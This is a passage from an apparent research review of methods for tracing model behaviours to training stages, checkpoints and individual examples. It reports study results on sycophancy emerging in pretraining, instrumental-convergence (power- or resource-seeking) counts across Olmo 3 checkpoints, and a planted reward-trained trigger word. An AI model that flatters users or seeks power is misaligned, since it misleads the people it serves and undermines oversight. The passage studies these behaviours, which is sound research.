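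The curvature comes from the path training actually took, so the method works well only if training would have taken a similar path without the stage. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Pretraining is large and early, so it is the hardest stage to assess this way.

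The estimates were tested by retraining models with individual stages skipped. On handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged about 0.95. The table shows the results of three harder tests, each with three stages.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
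| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

For photographs, the estimates are better for later stages, as the theory suggests, but for X-rays they are worst for the last stage. Accuracy here is measured by correlation across test examples, which would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true effect. The correlations show that the method is good at finding which examples a stage affected, but they aren't enough for a developer to say how many points of a gap the stage explains.

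In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues divided a training run into ten stages and looked for the stages that had taught a hair-color model to rely on gender. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores and retraining reduced the model's reliance on gender, while skipping the stage with the lowest score increased it. The method can therefore help a team choose which comparisons are worth a retraining run.

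The method is less suited to dividing the gap between two recipes among their stages. It estimates the effect of skipping a stage, whereas a developer usually wants to know the effect of replacing recipe B's version of the stage with recipe A's. Its estimate for skipping two stages is always the sum of its estimates for skipping each one, so it cannot represent an interaction between them. If a behavior needs both stages, each gets credit for the whole joint effect, as happens when stages are removed from recipe B one at a time.

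The calculation also holds the later training data fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model without the earlier stage would have written and trained on different responses, and the method leaves out the effects of that difference. That would exclude much of the feedback loop that OpenAI suspects in the goblin case. The method also needs detailed records of the training run, and Zhang and colleagues say its use on large models remains an open question.

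### Comparing successive checkpoints

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage. Researchers can then compare a model before and after reinforcement learning without training anything. Apart from seed noise, the stage caused any difference they find, but the comparison measures only the combined effect of everything in that stage on one particular starting model.

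Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on addition problems. The final model, which had gone through reinforcement learning, wrote reasoning that led to more correct answers than the earlier checkpoints' reasoning did, even when an earlier checkpoint used the final model's reasoning to give the answer. This improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning as a method, because each training stage also had its own data, including a significant amount of mathematics. Dalton warns that the comparison does not separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of the data and other choices.

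Checkpoint comparisons are sequential decompositions, so the credit they assign to each training stage also depends on the order of the stages. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), an older model in the same series failed a recall test 194 of 400 times after pretraining, 58 times after supervised fine-tuning, 49 times after DPO and 48 times after reinforcement learning. This comparison attributes 93% of the improvement to supervised fine-tuning. But the later stages had few failures left to fix, and nobody ran them directly on the pretrained model to see how many they could have fixed.

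The choice of checkpoint can reverse the sign of an effect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks that could reveal instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or resources because they help with almost any goal. The behavior appeared in 19 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, 29 after DPO, 35 after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and 9 at the end. Compared with the DPO checkpoint, the count was therefore 6 higher after 200 steps of reinforcement learning but 20 lower at the end. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed habits that models had picked up from fine-tuning data and found that later stages sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

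For sycophancy, the answer also depends on how we define the behavior. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. They gave each checkpoint a moral question and a verdict it had supposedly just reached, then had the user disagree. In most series, models already gave in to users before post-training. At the end of one Olmo 3 model's first pretraining stage, the user's disagreement made the model 24 points more likely to abandon its verdict. This effect reached 59 points 2,000 steps into the next stage, which introduced data with instructions. Post-training changed the average effect only moderately, by a median of 11 points up or down across the series.

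Post-training mostly determined which questions a model gave in on. For one version of the open model Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the error in predicting where the finished model would give in, beyond what the finished model's answers without pressure could predict. Using a model with the same pretraining but different post-training removed only 19%. An investigator could therefore correctly trace the amount of sycophancy mainly to pretraining, and which questions triggered it mainly to post-training.

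### Separating the objective from the data

To separate the effect of a training stage's objective from the effect of its data, researchers have to train models that combine the two differently. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, did this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the original model and trains on the correct ones. Both methods used the same number of sampled answers and the same prompts, which were either all easy or of mixed difficulty. The table shows accuracy averaged over three seeds.

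| | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% |

The gap between the top left and bottom right cells is 12.9 points. Switching the method accounts for 8.4 or 9.2 of those points (65% to 71%), depending on the order in which the factors are switched. The estimated interaction is under a point, although results varied too much across seeds to rule out a larger one. Poor tuning of the weaker method is unlikely to explain the difference, because Chaudhry searched for good settings for rejection sampling and used an existing recipe for GRPO.

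But "the method" combines several factors. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, and it samples new answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps. In a related comparison, on 73 prompts that the original model sometimes got right, GRPO led by 10.9 points. When the other method collected new answers from the latest model in three rounds, the gap shrank by 3.2 points. Some of the objective's apparent advantage therefore came from the data the model generated during training. A factorial experiment with reinforcement learning can hold the prompts fixed, but the responses depend partly on the objective.

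### Tracing behavior to single training examples

An investigator might try to avoid these problems by finding the exact examples that taught a model a behavior. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this in reinforcement learning with a planted behavior, so that the right answer was known. The model learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from a few supervised examples and then from a bonus reward for some of the outputs that contained "QZXBT".

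In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal had confirmed by retraining that the bonus outputs contributed to the behavior. Removing them lowered its rate by 35, 15 and 30 points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other outputs had no effect.

Methods that don't retrain the model were much less successful. They compare the weight changes that an example would cause with those that would make the behavior more likely. They picked out bonus outputs more than four times as often as chance would, but mostly by finding the steps at which the model learned anything at all. GRPO learns only when the answers it compares have different rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. Among the steps where the model did learn, the methods did no better than chance. Ranking training steps by the size of their weight changes, without reference to the behavior, did as well or better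 on two of the three seeds.

Examining each output separately didn't solve the problem. After correcting for how natural the text was to the model, one method scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which Nautiyal counted as a real signal. On new outputs from the same saved model, the method scored 0.53, which did not count. Nautiyal tested only one small model with a very artificial behavior, but a planted word should be easier to trace than flattery. Nautiyal also cites work showing that sycophancy comes from examples spread throughout preference data, so filtering them out would mean discarding much of the data. In such a case, there may be no short list of examples responsible for the behavior.

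Retraining can still test a narrower hypothesis about the data. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which researchers choose test questions on which a model shows the behavior, find the documents they suspect, edit them, and repeat that part of training from a saved checkpoint. For example, to test whether a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", they can edit the documents so that the two words no longer appear together. The paper's case studies on facts and gender bias found that existing ways of identifying relevant documents do not fully explain what models learn. Nadkarni and colleagues designed the procedure for pretraining but say it could apply to other stages. OpenAI could use it to replace only the creature examples in a model's fine-tuning data while leaving the reward unchanged.
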